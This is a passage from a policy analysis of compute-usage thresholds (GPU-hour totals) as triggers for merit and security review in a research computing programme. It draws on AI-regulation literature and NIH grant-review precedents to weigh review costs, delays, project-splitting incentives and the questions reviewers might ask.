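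*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who goes further and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". On this view, a programme's reviewers would do better to focus on what the models can do and who is using them.

### The reply that a total only starts a review

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is related to a model's error in predicting text, that error to the model's capabilities, and the capabilities to risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They therefore want thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter". Exceeding a threshold would lead to a notification and a closer assessment, whose results would determine what the developer has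 to do.

Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder a trigger's measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. A total in GPU-hours is a very crude measure, so passing 50,000 could reasonably lead to a short questionnaire but would not justify cancelling an award.

Epoch AI accepts that compute has practical advantages. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable between organisations. It could help regulators choose which models to examine, although Epoch AI warns that it may become less useful for this too.

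However, the case for an initial filter does not necessarily support a running total. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training. They think measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be extremely burdensome. Their argument also concerns the largest general-purpose models, where a threshold excludes almost everybody. A threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours on a public machine would also catch climate simulations and protein studies.

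One advantage of a computing centre's total over the legal thresholds is that it normally includes inference, the running of a finished model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing threshold rules places any duties on inference. But including inference makes the total even less informative about how much training any one model has had.

For security vetting, the sceptics are probably right about totals on their own, because asking about hazardous subjects on the application form would probably identify more risky work than any count of GPU-hours. A total becomes more useful once the programme knows the subject is hazardous. For merit review, most of the argument about capabilities is irrelevant, because an hour on a GPU is unavailable to other researchers whatever the resulting model can do. But the objection about age still applies, and it is a reason to prefer a trailing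 window to a lifetime total.

### Reviewers' hours, delays and new projects

Suppose a full review takes three experts five hours each. For the programme with 100 slow projects, the combined rule with a lifetime total would take 1,500 hours of expert time a year from the seventh year on. Counting from the last full review would reduce this to about 210 hours a year.

A short check before the full review would save more time. If a staff member could clear four in five of the projects after an hour's work on each, the total would fall below 60 hours a year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides the work similarly. According to the law firm Kennedys, companies carry out lighter evaluations at set trigger points and assess their whole safety framework at least once a year.

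Reviewing more often can also make each review worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

Triggers based on request size also create administrative work. NIH used to require applicants requesting $500,000 or more in direct costs in a single year to contact the relevant institute before applying. It dropped the requirement in December 2025 (Indiana University, 2025). NIH's *Updated Application Policies* (2025) presents the change as part of an effort to reduce administrative work.

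The main drawback for researchers is delay. A consumption-based trigger can interrupt a project mid-award, while staff and experiments wait. The combined rule starts the review when the team asks for more time, so a team that applies early enough may not have to stop. The programme can help by telling teams how close they are to the threshold and how long a review usually takes.

Any running total also gives teams a reason to restart the count under a new name. If compute is counted by project, the four-award team could present each award as a separate project. If it is counted by lead researcher, a professor could ask a colleague to lead the next project.

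NIH heard this concern in 2026, when it asked for comments on limiting how many grants one person can lead. Of the nearly 3,300 responses, about 40% opposed the proposal and 27% supported it, but respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent all researchers. According to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026), people on both sides warned that researchers could hand over formal leadership of a project while keeping control of it. They also expected some researchers to combine their work into fewer, larger applications. In computing, larger applications might be a benefit, because reviewers would see the whole project at once.

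NINDS let researchers stay under its funding threshold by transferring a grant to another leader, if NIH approved the transfer and they completed it before the review. A computing programme could also require approval for a change of leader, and keep counting the project's earlier use in its total.

Penalties for splitting may have mixed effects. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985 for failing to report them, banks reported far more transactions but their customers became more evasive, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. If a computing review is short and rarely ends in refusal, teams have less reason to avoid it.

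### What to ask, and whether work continues

When a review is triggered, reviewers should establish what the earlier compute produced and whether the next award continues the same work. This would let them distinguish a slow project that trains a new model every year from one that has spent seven years on a single model.

Merit reviewers could first ask, as NIH's councils do, whether the new work is distinct from the researcher's other projects. For a renewal, NIH's 2012 policy also lets the councils consider the value of continuing a productive project. Computing reviewers could make allowances for fields that need large simulations, as NIH does for clinical trials, and ask for current evidence that the code runs efficiently.

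For security vetting, reviewers need to know which model the team is training, whose weights it started from, who has access to the result and whether the team plans to publish it. They should also compare the work with the original application. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests looking for purchases that exceed a project's expected scope and patterns of use that do not fit its stated purpose. One example is a customer that said it would run a finished model but appears to be training a new one.

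During a merit review, the team should normally keep the compute time it already has, since reviewers are deciding only on the next award. If that time runs out, a small bridging award could keep the work going. NINDS similarly let researchers exceed its funding threshold for up to 90 days so that their support did not lapse.

Ninety days of normal use would be too generous a limit for some computing projects. The four-award project would use 15,000 GPU-hours in that time, which is the whole amount under review. A month's normal use would be a safer limit, at 5,000 GPU-hours for the four-award project and about 670 for the slow one. The programme would then have to finish most reviews within a month, which is roughly how long Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for a comprehensive assessment.

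Security vetting may require more caution, but a large total is not evidence of wrongdoing and is a poor reason to stop a team's jobs. The programme could withhold new time until it has the answers, and suspend running jobs only if it has a specific concern. The team can resume training from a saved copy after a pause. The programme could also ask the team not to publish the model's weights during the review, because nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded.
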